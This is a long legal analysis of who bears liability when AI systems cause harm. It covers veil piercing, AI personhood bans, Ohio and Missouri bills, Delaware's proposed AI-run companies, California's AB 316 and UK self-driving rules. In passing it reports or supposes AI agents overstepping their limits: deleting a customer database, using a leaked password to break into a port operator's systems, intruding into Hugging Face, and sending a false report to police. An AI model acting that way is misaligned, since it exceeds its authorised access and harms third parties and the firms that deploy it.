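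In response, chatbot makers can cite a 1991 case in which the same court refused to treat *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as a product. Two readers had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges compared a chart to a compass and the book to a guide on how to use one. They worried that strict liability for ideas would discourage authors and publishers. A chatbot that calculates a drug dose for a nurse is more like the compass, and one that discusses philosophy is more like the book. The judges also suggested in passing that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product, though they were not thinking of software that can talk about anything.

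The objection is also much weaker when the two statements concern what a company can do. To show how burdensome the law was, xAI told the Colorado court that it could change Grok's answers by giving different weight to its training data, adding fixed safeguards or adjusting how the model chooses what to include. The truth of that statement does not depend on whether a judge is applying the First Amendment, defamation law or product liability. If xAI later told the restaurant owner that it could not influence what Grok said about people like her, it would contradict itself about a fact.

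## Alter ego and veil piercing: Ohio's bill and companies run by AI

xAI's statements in Colorado would probably not bind the sister company that runs X, because the law treats the two as separate persons. A company owns its own property and owes its own debts, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. This *limited liability* lets people put money into a risky business without staking their homes on it. It also lets a large firm move a risky activity, such as running AI agents, into a small subsidiary that could never pay for a serious accident.

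Courts occasionally pierce the corporate veil, meaning they disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner and make the owner pay. Most American states use a two-part test. The claimant must show that the company was its owner's alter ego, with such a unity of interest and ownership that it had no real existence of its own, and that respecting the separation would sanction a fraud or promote injustice. Judges look at whether the owner mixed its own money with the company's, whether the company kept proper records, and whether it had enough capital for its business.

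### Ten taxi companies

In New York, a taxi ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to a company that owned two cabs and carried the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. One of its shareholders, William Carlton, had an interest in ten such companies. Walkovszky sued Carlton personally, alleging that the ten companies were really one business with shared finances, supplies, repairs, staff and garages.

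New York's highest court rejected that claim as Walkovszky had pleaded it, in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). Judge Fuld wrote that if the ten companies were fragments of one enterprise, the whole enterprise should be liable for the accident. That would let Walkovszky collect from the other nine companies, but to reach Carlton's own money he had to show that Carlton was using the company to carry on his personal business. Fuld added that buying only the minimum insurance was not fraud, and that the legislature could raise the minimum if it was too low. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that limited liability should not protect people who deliberately set up companies too poor to pay for the accidents that taxis are bound to cause. Walkovszky later amended his complaint, and the courts let the new version proceed.

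A claimant can sometimes hold a parent company liable without piercing the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its subsidiary had polluted. The Supreme Court held that the parent was liable for the subsidiary's conduct only if a court pierced the veil, but was liable for its own conduct if it had itself managed the plant's pollution. Ordinary supervision, such as monitoring the subsidiary's budget, did not count. Courts should presume that someone with posts at both companies acted for the subsidiary when running its plant. But one man who worked only for the parent had played a conspicuous part in the plant's environmental affairs, so the Court sent the case back to have his role examined more closely.

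English courts pierce the veil much less often. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption confined the doctrine to people who deliberately use a company they control to evade a legal duty they already owe. Michael Prest had not done that, because his companies owned the family's houses long before his marriage broke down. His wife got the houses anyway, because the court found that the companies held them on trust for him.

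### Separate for debts, identical for rights

Owners sometimes want a court to disregard the separation between them and their company for their own benefit. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with more than 13,000 employees, objected to a federal rule requiring its health insurance to cover contraception. The Green family, who owned the chain, believed that four of the required methods could end a human life after conception. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the company could claim protection under a religious freedom statute. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that a company can do nothing apart from the people who own it, run it and work for it, so protecting its religious exercise protects theirs.

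Justice Ginsburg objected in her dissent that people who incorporate a business separate themselves from it and escape its obligations. She asked why the separation should hold only when it suits those in control. If a customer slipped in one of the shops, the Greens would not be liable for Hobby Lobby's debts, yet the company could rely on their faith to object to a government requirement. Her objection is close to Schneier's complaint about AI companies.

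The reply is that limited liability only determines who pays a company's debts. Legislatures grant it openly and have never required owners to give up other legal interests in return. The statute protected the religious exercise of a "person", a word that federal law normally defines to include corporations, and churches are often corporations too. The Greens had not taken inconsistent positions in different courts on whether Hobby Lobby was separate from them. This is convincing as an account of the law, but it does less to answer Ginsburg's point about fairness, because the customer who slips never agreed to the owners' limited liability.

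Before the ruling, the law professor Stephen Bainbridge had proposed using *reverse veil piercing*, in which the owners themselves ask a court to disregard the company. This would have made the benefit riskier to claim, because owners who proved that they and their company were one might have given their creditors evidence for ordinary veil piercing. The majority did not require reverse piercing, so an AI group could similarly defend a chatbot's output as the whole group's expression and still insist that only one small subsidiary owes damages for it.

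### No veil between a developer and its model

Veil piercing lets a court look behind a company's separate legal personality to whoever controls it. It does not answer the autonomy description, because an AI system has no legal personality to look behind. OpenAI and ChatGPT are not two legal persons whom a court could treat as one. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot had no separate personality to disregard, and the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website.

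A claimant who asked a court to pierce the veil between a model and its developer would make her own case harder. She would concede that the two are separate unless she can prove otherwise, and she would have to show fraud or injustice. Without that concession, she can sue the developer directly for negligence or under product liability law.

The doctrine can still serve as an analogy. A model owns nothing, keeps no accounts and exists because its developer made it, so it resembles the most extreme kind of alter ego. But the analogy is risky because courts pierce the veil when the owner controls too much, so a developer could argue that a system it supervised very little was not its alter ego. A firm should not be able to reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

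The doctrine applies literally between companies, and AI firms often have complicated structures. For example, LASST sued two OpenAI entities, and a judge could hold one liable but not the other.

### Who gets the assets and who gets the blame in Ohio

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in September 2025, would regulate both the status of AI systems and the companies behind them. It would declare that AI systems are not sentient and cannot be legal persons, own property or serve as a company's director or manager. It would also void any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable.

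Two sections of Ohio's bill come close to writing consistent attribution into law. Section 1357.05(B) attributes everything an AI system generates or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Section 1357.06 makes harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", and developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect caused the harm.

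If one company builds a system and uses it in its own business, that company both owns the assets and is liable for the harm. In the case of PocketOS's deleted database, the assets and the liability might fall to different companies, because Anthropic, PocketOS and the maker of Cursor all had some responsibility for development, deployment or operation. Section 1357.05(B), which covers assets, refers to a single person and gives no way of choosing among the three. Section 1357.06, which covers harm, applies much more clearly to PocketOS, which employed the agent. Under this wording, Anthropic could claim a share of what the agent produced even if PocketOS were liable to its customers for the deleted database.

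The bill's definition of "owner" partly closes this gap, because it covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. Anthropic created the model, so it is an owner too. But Section 1357.06 applies only to an owner who "directed or employed" the AI, and Anthropic could argue that it did neither on the day the database disappeared.

Another flaw in the asset rule is that it covers assets an AI system merely manages. If a bank used AI to invest a customer's savings, a literal reading would attribute the savings to the bank. A court would surely avoid that result, but the drafters could have prevented it by attributing assets and harm to the same defined party.

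### Does Ohio's bill make piercing easier?

Section 1357.11 protects parent companies, controlling entities and "key stakeholders", a term it does not define, from veil piercing over violations of the new law. They lose the protection if the claimant proves any one of these grounds:

- Someone intentionally gave an AI subsidiary too little capital, in order to evade paying damages.
- Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
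- The parent, controlling entity or key stakeholder directly controlled decisions about AI development, deployment or risk while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

Whether this widens or narrows the law depends on Ohio's existing test, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Belvedere* in 1993 and revised in *Dombroski v. WellPoint* in 2008. A claimant must prove that the owner's control was so complete that the company had no separate mind, will or existence. She must also prove that the owner used this control to commit fraud, an illegal act or "a similarly unlawful act" against her, and that she suffered a loss as a result. Kimberly Dombroski alleged that her insurer had acted in bad faith by refusing to pay for a cochlear implant. The court would not let her hold the insurer's parent company liable, because it wanted to reserve piercing for extreme misconduct by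 shareholders.

The listed grounds are easier to meet than that. Deliberately underfunding a subsidiary is not necessarily fraudulent or illegal, and the direct-control ground could apply to many technology groups. If proving one ground were enough, the bill would widen Ohio law considerably.

But under the bill there is no liability "unless" the claimant proves a listed ground, which makes a ground necessary without making it sufficient. A parent could argue that the claimant must also satisfy *Belvedere*. This reading fits the words better, and on it the bill narrows the law. Strohacker (2025) likewise writes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary for legislators, that parents "may only be held liable" if the claimant shows one of the grounds. His summary goes further than the bill, because it leaves out that the rule applies only to veil piercing. Section 1357.11 would not stop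 someone from suing a parent for its own conduct, as in *Bestfoods*.

Section 1357.11(B), by contrast, forbids companies to use exemptions from liability under Ohio law to "evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI systems", particularly where they were reckless, negligent or deceptive. Limited liability is such an exemption, so a claimant could argue that it is lost whenever a company's negligence with AI injures somebody. That would defeat the protection in the first half of the section. The legislature could remove the doubt by stating whether the grounds replace the existing test or add to it.

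The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* went to the House Technology and Innovation Committee and does not appear to have left the committee, though it has had time to.

### Missouri's clearer wording, and the personhood bans

Missouri legislators considered almost the same grounds in 2025 and worded them better. Under the Missouri General Assembly's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, courts "may pierce the corporate veil" if an AI system causes significant harm and one of the grounds applies. This appears to give courts a new power to pierce, although "may" leaves the decision to the judge. The bill also voids any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system.

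In 2026, a House committee combined two new bills into the Missouri General Assembly's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, which no longer included the veil-piercing clause. The committee kept the rules on assets and harm and the ban on shifting blame. It also added protection from punitive damages and criminal liability, even for gross negligence, for developers and deployers that followed recognised standards for managing AI risk. One clause provides that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer". The drafters presumably meant the deployer, but as written the clause would excuse developers from their own wrongs.

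The White House opposed a related bill in the Missouri Senate. Mitchell (2026), in *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*, reports that two Republican senators stalled it because they feared losing almost $90 million in federal money for rural broadband. A White House official told the bill's sponsor, Joe Nicola, that it was overly broad, and by April Nicola was working on an eleventh version. None of the Missouri bills appears to have become law.

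Simpler bans on AI personhood have had more success than Ohio's bill. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. Oklahoma's House passed another by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". Rost accepts that aim but criticises the bans for settling a scientific question permanently. He would add an expiry date, or a review if scientists' understanding of AI changed.

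Bans on AI personhood change little about liability. American courts already treat AI systems as things, and a firm that says "the system did it by itself" is usually arguing that nobody is liable, not that the system should pay. California's AB 316 deals with that argument directly. A ban on personhood also leaves firms free to put an AI agent into an ordinary company that has very little money.

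### A $5 million loss and a $100,000 subsidiary

Suppose a logistics group sets up a subsidiary with $100,000 to run an AI agent that books freight. The agent finds a leaked password, enters a port operator's computers and deletes its schedules, and the port operator loses $5 million. The port operator sues the subsidiary for negligence and wins, but the subsidiary has no insurance and can pay only $100,000. The port operator wants the other $4.9 million from the group.

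In New York, *Walkovszky* suggests that thin funding would not be enough by itself to pierce the veil. But Judge Fuld was deferring to a legislature that had decided how much insurance a taxi needed. If no legislature has made that decision for AI agents, a judge has less reason to assume that $100,000 was acceptable, and Judge Keating's dissent becomes more persuasive.

Under Ohio's existing test, the port operator would have to show that the group used its control to commit fraud or a similarly unlawful act, and setting up a small subsidiary is neither. House Bill 469 would help the port operator only if there were evidence such as an executive's email saying that $100,000 was the most the group wanted to lose when the agent went wrong. Even then, the group could argue that the port operator must also meet the *Belvedere* test. The same email would give a court in Missouri the power to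 pierce the veil under the 2025 bill. In England it would probably make no difference, because the group owed the port operator nothing when it created the subsidiary.

However, Ohio's rules might not help the port operator if the subsidiary was formed in Delaware, because American courts often apply the law of the state where a company was formed. Persuading a Delaware court to pierce the veil is "a high bar", according to Today's General Counsel's *Managing Risks of Veil Piercing Liability*, though judges there do consider whether the company had enough capital. Texas law can be stricter. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas' Statutory Standard* describes a ruling that undercapitalisation was legally irrelevant because the claimant had to show actual fraud for the owner's direct personal benefit. The Texas statute mainly covers contract debts,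 so an outsider suing in tort might face an easier test.

There is a good reason to treat outsiders better. JD Supra quotes a Delaware judge who explained that piercing cases usually involve torts, where the victim had no chance to address the risk in a contract. A customer of the freight subsidiary could have checked its accounts or demanded a guarantee from the group, but the port operator did not know the subsidiary existed.

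The port operator's best claim is probably against the group for its own conduct. If the group's own engineers gave the agent unrestricted internet access, or ignored earlier signs that it was trying passwords, the port operator can sue the group for negligence and recover the whole $5 million without piercing the corporate veil. The group would answer that those engineers also held posts at the subsidiary and were acting for it, and *Bestfoods* would partly support that answer. The port operator would therefore look for evidence of who set the agent's permissions and whom they were working for at the time.

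### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Some lawmakers have considered the opposite approach, giving AI systems a legal identity backed by money. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Many AI and legal experts objected, and by 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea.

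Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a version built on company law. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) is a draft bill that would create a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage it, and a single person or company, known as the member, would own it. The AIC, but not the AI agent, would be a legal person that can own things and be sued. The draft would therefore create a veil between an AI system and the firm behind it, which does not exist today.

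AICs would at first exist only in a supervised 30-month trial. A committee including the state's Attorney General and Chief Justice would approve each AIC, and officials could shut it down. AICs would have to warn the businesses they deal with about the trial and the owner's protection from liability.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous businesses will appear whatever the law does, and that a legal identity gives victims "a defined target" with capital behind it. They expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the law provides no such identity. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* raises a concern about the plan's authorship. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would sit on the committee and help run the trial.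 John Nay, who also co-wrote *The Phantom Agent*, founded and runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework.

The argument about a target is strongest for software that nobody admits to owning. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps publishing, collecting payments and paying its bills after every record of its owner has vanished. He would let the first person to take control of such a system become its owner, and would offer a bounty if nobody wanted it. But people who hide their ownership to avoid tax or lawsuits are unlikely to register an AIC, so the owners who register are the ones a victim could already find and sue.

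The draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join is the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield, as with "any limited liability company".

Section 81-303 goes somewhat further than that comparison suggests. If the AIC had adequate capital when the agent acted, a claimant could not make the owner pay solely because the AIC was the owner's "instrumentality", or under the law of agency. This rules out both an alter ego claim and the argument that the AIC acted as its owner's agent. The owner would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft's definition of a wilful violation favours claimants, because it is enough that a person should have known the conduct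 was of a prohibited kind. The owner also remains liable for its own conduct, so the port operator could still sue the logistics group over permissions the group's engineers had set.

One part of the draft would help claimants against the AIC itself by presuming that an AI agent and its company know whatever the agent knows or can work out from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This is very close to what Ayres and Balkin proposed, and it would supply much of the knowledge that LASST has trouble proving against OpenAI. But the draft would attribute that knowledge to the AIC, which might have only $100,000.

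The shield may not protect the owner as intended. Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"*, notes that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether it would. The draft's rules on capital are also unclear. An owner must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors may enforce that duty. Once the freight agent had caused $5 million of harm, the AIC's debts would far exceed its assets. Read literally, the draft would then oblige the logistics group to make up the shortfall, and the port operator could force it to. But the draft also provides that an owner does not owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the owner. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, with $4.9 million at stake.

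Critics have focused on the shield. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker found it too generous. In October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about the plan and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do. The bill was still a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), and legislators are likely to take it up next year.

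### Fifty small companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, a critic of AI personhood, thinks capital requirements for each company will not work. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) sets out his argument that, because AI entities are cheap to create, an owner can split one business among many of them, each with very little money.

Suppose the logistics group runs 50 freight agents. If one subsidiary with $5 million runs them all, the port operator gets everything it is owed. If the group instead puts each agent into its own subsidiary with $100,000, its total investment is the same, but the port operator gets only $100,000. Carlton's taxi business worked the same way, except that each of his companies needed a couple of cabs. Delaware's committee could refuse to approve 50 AICs for one owner during the trial. If AICs later became an ordinary part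 of state law, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes, someone would need to write a rule against splitting a business this way.

Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control. Fuld thought a court could do this when several companies were really one enterprise, and Zucca would do it by statute. The port operator would then be paid in full.

If all 50 agents ran on the same model and a single flaw made every one of them delete somebody's records, the losses would come to $250 million, and the group's $5 million would again cover 2%. Insurers normally cope with accidents by spreading the losses over many customers who are unlikely to suffer at once, but a shared flaw can hit many of them together. The developer is in the best position to prevent such a flaw. Zucca therefore wants developers to be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and to hold capital to pay for it.

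He also warns against copying the solvency rules for insurance companies, which require enough capital to survive 99.5% of cases. A failure that happens once in 500 years falls outside that calculation, so a developer that made it less likely would gain almost nothing under the rule. Holding capital for such rare disasters would be expensive and would favour the largest firms, as developers will object, but without it the victims carry the risk.

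Delaware's draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. The draft also generally requires the AIC to reimburse its owner for claims made against them as owner, which could use up money that victims need. A legislature that wanted victims to be paid could make insurance compulsory, as it does with cars, without creating a new legal person. It would also have to keep the minimum realistic, because a legal minimum can be too low, as in Walkovszky, where the taxi had all the insurance that New York required.

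## California's ban on the autonomy defence

Under Delaware's draft, a company run by an AI agent would pay for the agent's mistakes, and the company's owner usually would not. California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) deals with firms that try to avoid liability more crudely, by blaming the AI system itself. The bill added one short section to the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026.

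### What the section says

California *Civil Code section 1714.46(a)* defines AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence the physical or virtual world. A claimant therefore doesn't have to prove that the system was highly autonomous. A spam filter that learned its rules from examples would probably qualify, while a simple thermostat would not.

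Subsection (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, including companies that build a model, adapt it, put it into a product or use it. If one of PocketOS's customers sued in California over the deleted database, the subsection would apply to PocketOS, Anthropic and the maker of Cursor. It covers a business even if that business knew little about how the model worked, so Baker Botts suggests that businesses check what their contracts require suppliers to pay for.

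None of these defendants may assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and that argument "shall not be a defense". A judge can't dismiss a claim on that ground, and a lawyer can't use the argument to seek a jury's sympathy.

Subsection (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". An affirmative defence is a reason the defendant should win even if the plaintiff's allegations are true, for example that she sued too late. Causation and foreseeability aren't usually affirmative defences, because in a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove them. The drafting is loose but probably harmless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), explains that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may still present evidence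 in reply.

The subsection also still allows evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". A California jury can therefore divide the blame between a company and a careless user, much as the Florida jury did with Tesla and McGee. It can't assign a share to the AI system, which is not a person. A defendant who called the system an "entity" to give it a share would be making the argument that subsection (b) forbids.

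### A defence nobody had won with

Two outside groups sponsored AB 316, which in California means they proposed the bill and campaigned for it. Both the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the Organization for Social Media Safety were worried about delay. The institute wrote that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop. The other sponsor didn't want to "wait decades for litigation to unfold" while technology companies tried out new theories. The bill's author, Assemblymember Krell, argued that companies benefiting from AI should also be responsible for the harm it causes, which is the principle of consistent attribution.

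TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that a court could use it to exclude "any evidence related to an AI or automated system", including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The worry was reasonable for the version they read, which had no subsection (c). A company sued over a crash has to explain what its software did, and almost any explanation will describe the software doing something by itself. TechNet also predicted that the bill would create strict liability.

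The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in June 2025 that the bill only stopped defendants from saying that AI had caused the harm on its own. On 2 September the Senate added subsection (c) to put this in the text. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents, but the office had checked the list on the day of the amendment, so the groups may not have had time to reconsider. The amendment meets most of their objection, and Baker Botts agrees that the law does not create strict liability.

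The committee had found "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses". It described only one attempt, by Air Canada, and attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, although the words were the tribunal's. Zohar (2025) called the bill "largely preemptive" in *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, an analysis for the Assembly's final vote. Companies sued over AI had relied on the First Amendment, Section 230 and gaps in the plaintiff's proof.

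The law may therefore add little. Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway. The ordinary rules on causation support that view, because an AI system's output is connected to the firm that built the system or set it to work.

Without AB 316, claimants would have had to argue against the autonomy defence in case after case until an appeal court settled the question. The Children's Advocacy Institute put the median time for a California appeal alone at about a year and a half. AB 316 saves claimants that argument and removes some of the pressure defendants could have used to settle cheaply. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected that more people might sue as a result, at a cost to the courts of roughly $10,500 a day. If no defendant had ever won with the defence, though, banning it is unlikely to change the outcome of many cases.

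### The recalled heaters

Suppose a company that manages apartment buildings in Sacramento uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent has made 20,000 purchases without a safety problem. When its usual suppliers run out of electric heaters, it finds an online marketplace that nobody had told it about and buys forty there. The manufacturer had recalled that model because it catches fire. One of the heaters burns a tenant, who sues the management company for negligence.

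| What the company wants to argue | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose those heaters by itself, so we are not liable | No |
| We could not have foreseen that it would buy a dangerous heater | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| A careful human buyer would have bought the same heaters, because nobody had published the recall | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| The seller knew about the recall, and the tenant left the heater against a curtain | Yes, as evidence of other people's fault |

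The first two arguments both start from the fact that no employee chose the heaters. In the first, the company treats that fact as decisive, but in the second it has to show what its staff knew and what they should have known. The tenant can then ask how they tested the agent, whether it had made odd purchases before, and why it could buy from unknown sellers.

The second argument could still bring the banned defence back if a judge made the mistake of asking whether the company could have foreseen the exact sequence of events. Nobody could have predicted that the suppliers would run out that week and that the agent would then find that marketplace and that model. The company would therefore win, and the agent's unpredictability would protect it as well as the autonomy defence would have.

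American law requires less. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that the defendant only has to be able to foresee the category of harm, and that with current AI systems it generally can. This matches what the Law Commission wrote about its household robot. A company that lets software buy electrical goods from anyone can foresee that some of them will be unsafe, so it should lose on this point.

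The category can't be too broad either, because "some harm to somebody" is always foreseeable. Suppose the heaters were safe, but the unusual order led the bank to freeze the company's account, so a contractor went unpaid and stopped repairing the lift, and a tenant was hurt in it. The company would have a good argument that it could not have foreseen the injury. That argument doesn't depend on the agent's autonomy, because the company could make it even if a human clerk had placed the order.

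Zohar's analysis describes the argument that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", which defendants might make, as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the amended bill expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. The sentence may be left over from an earlier version. A claimant could quote it to a judge, but the judge should follow subsection (c). The legislature could have avoided the problem by adding that an AI system's general unpredictability does not by itself make a harm unforeseeable.

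The tenant would still have been better off if a human clerk had bought the heaters. The company would have been vicariously liable for a clerk who carelessly failed to check for recalls, even if it had trained and supervised her perfectly. Vicarious liability probably doesn't cover software, so the tenant has to prove that the company itself was careless. AB 316 doesn't remove this burden, because it stops the company from escaping liability by calling the purchase the agent's act but doesn't attribute the purchase to the company.

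### Proving that more care would have helped

The tenant also has to show that she would not have been burned if the company had been careful. Some scholars think that opaque AI systems make this proof unworkable. Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks they exaggerate. A claimant in an American civil case only has to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, whereas some legal systems require close to 90% certainty. Courts also deal with similar uncertainty when a doctor makes a mistake and the patient might not have recovered even with proper care.

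The proof is easy if the missing precaution was simple. If the manufacturer had published the recall and the company never had the agent check for recalls, the tenant can show that a check would have stopped the purchase. She doesn't need to know how the model works.

Her case is harder if she sues the agent's developer for training it badly, because well-trained agents make mistakes too. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous purchase 5 times in 10,000, and a properly trained one would have done so 4 times. Unless she has other evidence, there is only a 20% chance that bad training explains her purchase, and she loses. If proper training would have reduced the rate to 1 in 10,000, the chance is 80%, and she wins on this point. In the first example, the developer could win without mentioning autonomy, so AB 316 would not help her.

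The "loss of chance" doctrine, which some courts apply in medical cases, would help. It lets a patient recover compensation for a reduced chance of getting better, even if the doctor's mistake probably made no difference. If courts applied it to the tenant's case, she might recover a fifth of her damages. Herbosch thinks courts should extend such rules to AI used in medicine, but accepts that other victims will struggle unless the law goes further. His suggestions include shifting the burden of proof to the firm and treating keeping logs as part of its duty of care.

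Baker Botts gives companies similar advice for their own protection. Without the autonomy defence, they need test results, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight to support their remaining arguments. The management company would struggle to show that it had supervised the agent carefully if it kept no record of what the agent bought or why.

### What firms may still say

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, wrote that the bill did not reduce the plaintiff's burden of proof or otherwise make her case easier to prove. The group had wanted a fuller set of liability rules for AI.

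The law still lets firms describe their AI as a mere tool, so a firm can stop blaming its software and blame its customers instead. OpenAI can still argue that Adam Raine got round ChatGPT's safeguards, and a carmaker can still blame the driver. Subsection (c) protects that kind of evidence. The evidence may well be true, and a company would have good reason to complain if it had to pay for every reckless user.

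AB 316 also doesn't limit the rights firms can claim. It restricts defendants, and xAI was the plaintiff when it called its choices in building Grok expressive acts. Defendants can still raise the First Amendment or Section 230, because the law allows other defences. AB 316 therefore doesn't prohibit anything Schneier objected to in OpenAI's answer in the Raine case.

### The first year in court

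No court appears to have applied the section by early December 2026. LASST relied on it in September when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI "and it is thus responsible". That conclusion does not follow, because the section removes a defence but LASST must still prove the rest of its case.

OpenAI could also argue that the section doesn't apply to this lawsuit. It covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. LASST can point to the hours its staff spent explaining the incident, but OpenAI can answer that LASST chose to spend them. A judge may have to settle this before considering the ban.

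California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the same break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Arguing foreseeability is sensible because it is one of the points that AB 316 leaves OpenAI free to contest.

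Four nonprofits described AI the opposite way the same month, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents "acting without human control" as they tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. AB 316 would prevent a defendant in California from using that description as a defence, but it does not limit what plaintiffs say.

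The nonprofits have a fair reason for using them. They allege that the lack of control is the companies' fault, because the companies knew they could not reliably control their systems and kept making them more capable. The companies could reply that they took every available precaution, but that would be risky because a judge might conclude that they should not have run the systems at all.

### Similar bills in other states

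Missouri's bills would also have stopped firms from shifting blame onto an AI system, and in some ways they went further than AB 316. According to the Missouri House of Representatives, the 2025 version made owners "responsible for demonstrating adequate safety features" in proportion to the harm their AI could do. If a court read that as a rule about proof, the management company would have to show that its purchasing agent had enough safeguards, rather than the tenant having to show that it lacked them. According to the House's summary, a 2026 bill would have required owners and developers to notify the authorities promptly after a death, a significant injury or major property damage. Those reports could give claimants evidence that would otherwise be hard to get.

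Other states have taken different approaches. In Tennessee, two Republican legislators filed a bill to exclude AI, software and "any type of machine" from the legal definition of a person, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*. The bill would leave the autonomy defence available, as do the personhood bans in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. A Texas AI law took effect on the same day as AB 316, but Baker Botts describes it as concerned mainly with intentional misconduct.

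A proposal in Kentucky would extend the idea to criminal law, which AB 316 does not cover. State representative Adrielle Camuel, a Lexington Democrat, wants to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, says the proposal targets people who use AI to commit crimes.

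Someone who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is already guilty of theft, because he intended the theft and used the agent as a tool. It is harder to convict anyone when an agent empties the account without being asked. Banning the autonomy defence would not produce a conviction, because the prosecutor would have the same trouble as LASST in finding a person who acted knowingly. Kentucky would need an offence that covers people who recklessly deploy an agent.

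## Holding makers to their own descriptions in advance: British and EU rules

California's AB 316 limits what a defendant can argue once somebody has been hurt. Britain has tried to settle the argument beforehand, at least for cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government decides whether a car counts as self-driving before anyone uses it as one, and a named company is then responsible for how the car drives. Makers of all other cars may not advertise them as self-driving. The European Union has two laws that also take account of what a maker says about its product, though neither goes as far.

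### What a carmaker takes on

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car only if it passes the *self-driving test*. The car must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and be able to do so safely and legally. It travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is watching the car or the road so that they can step in immediately, so a car that needs constant supervision fails the test. The government must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car can pass the test for some types of road, such as motorways, without passing it for others, such as country lanes.

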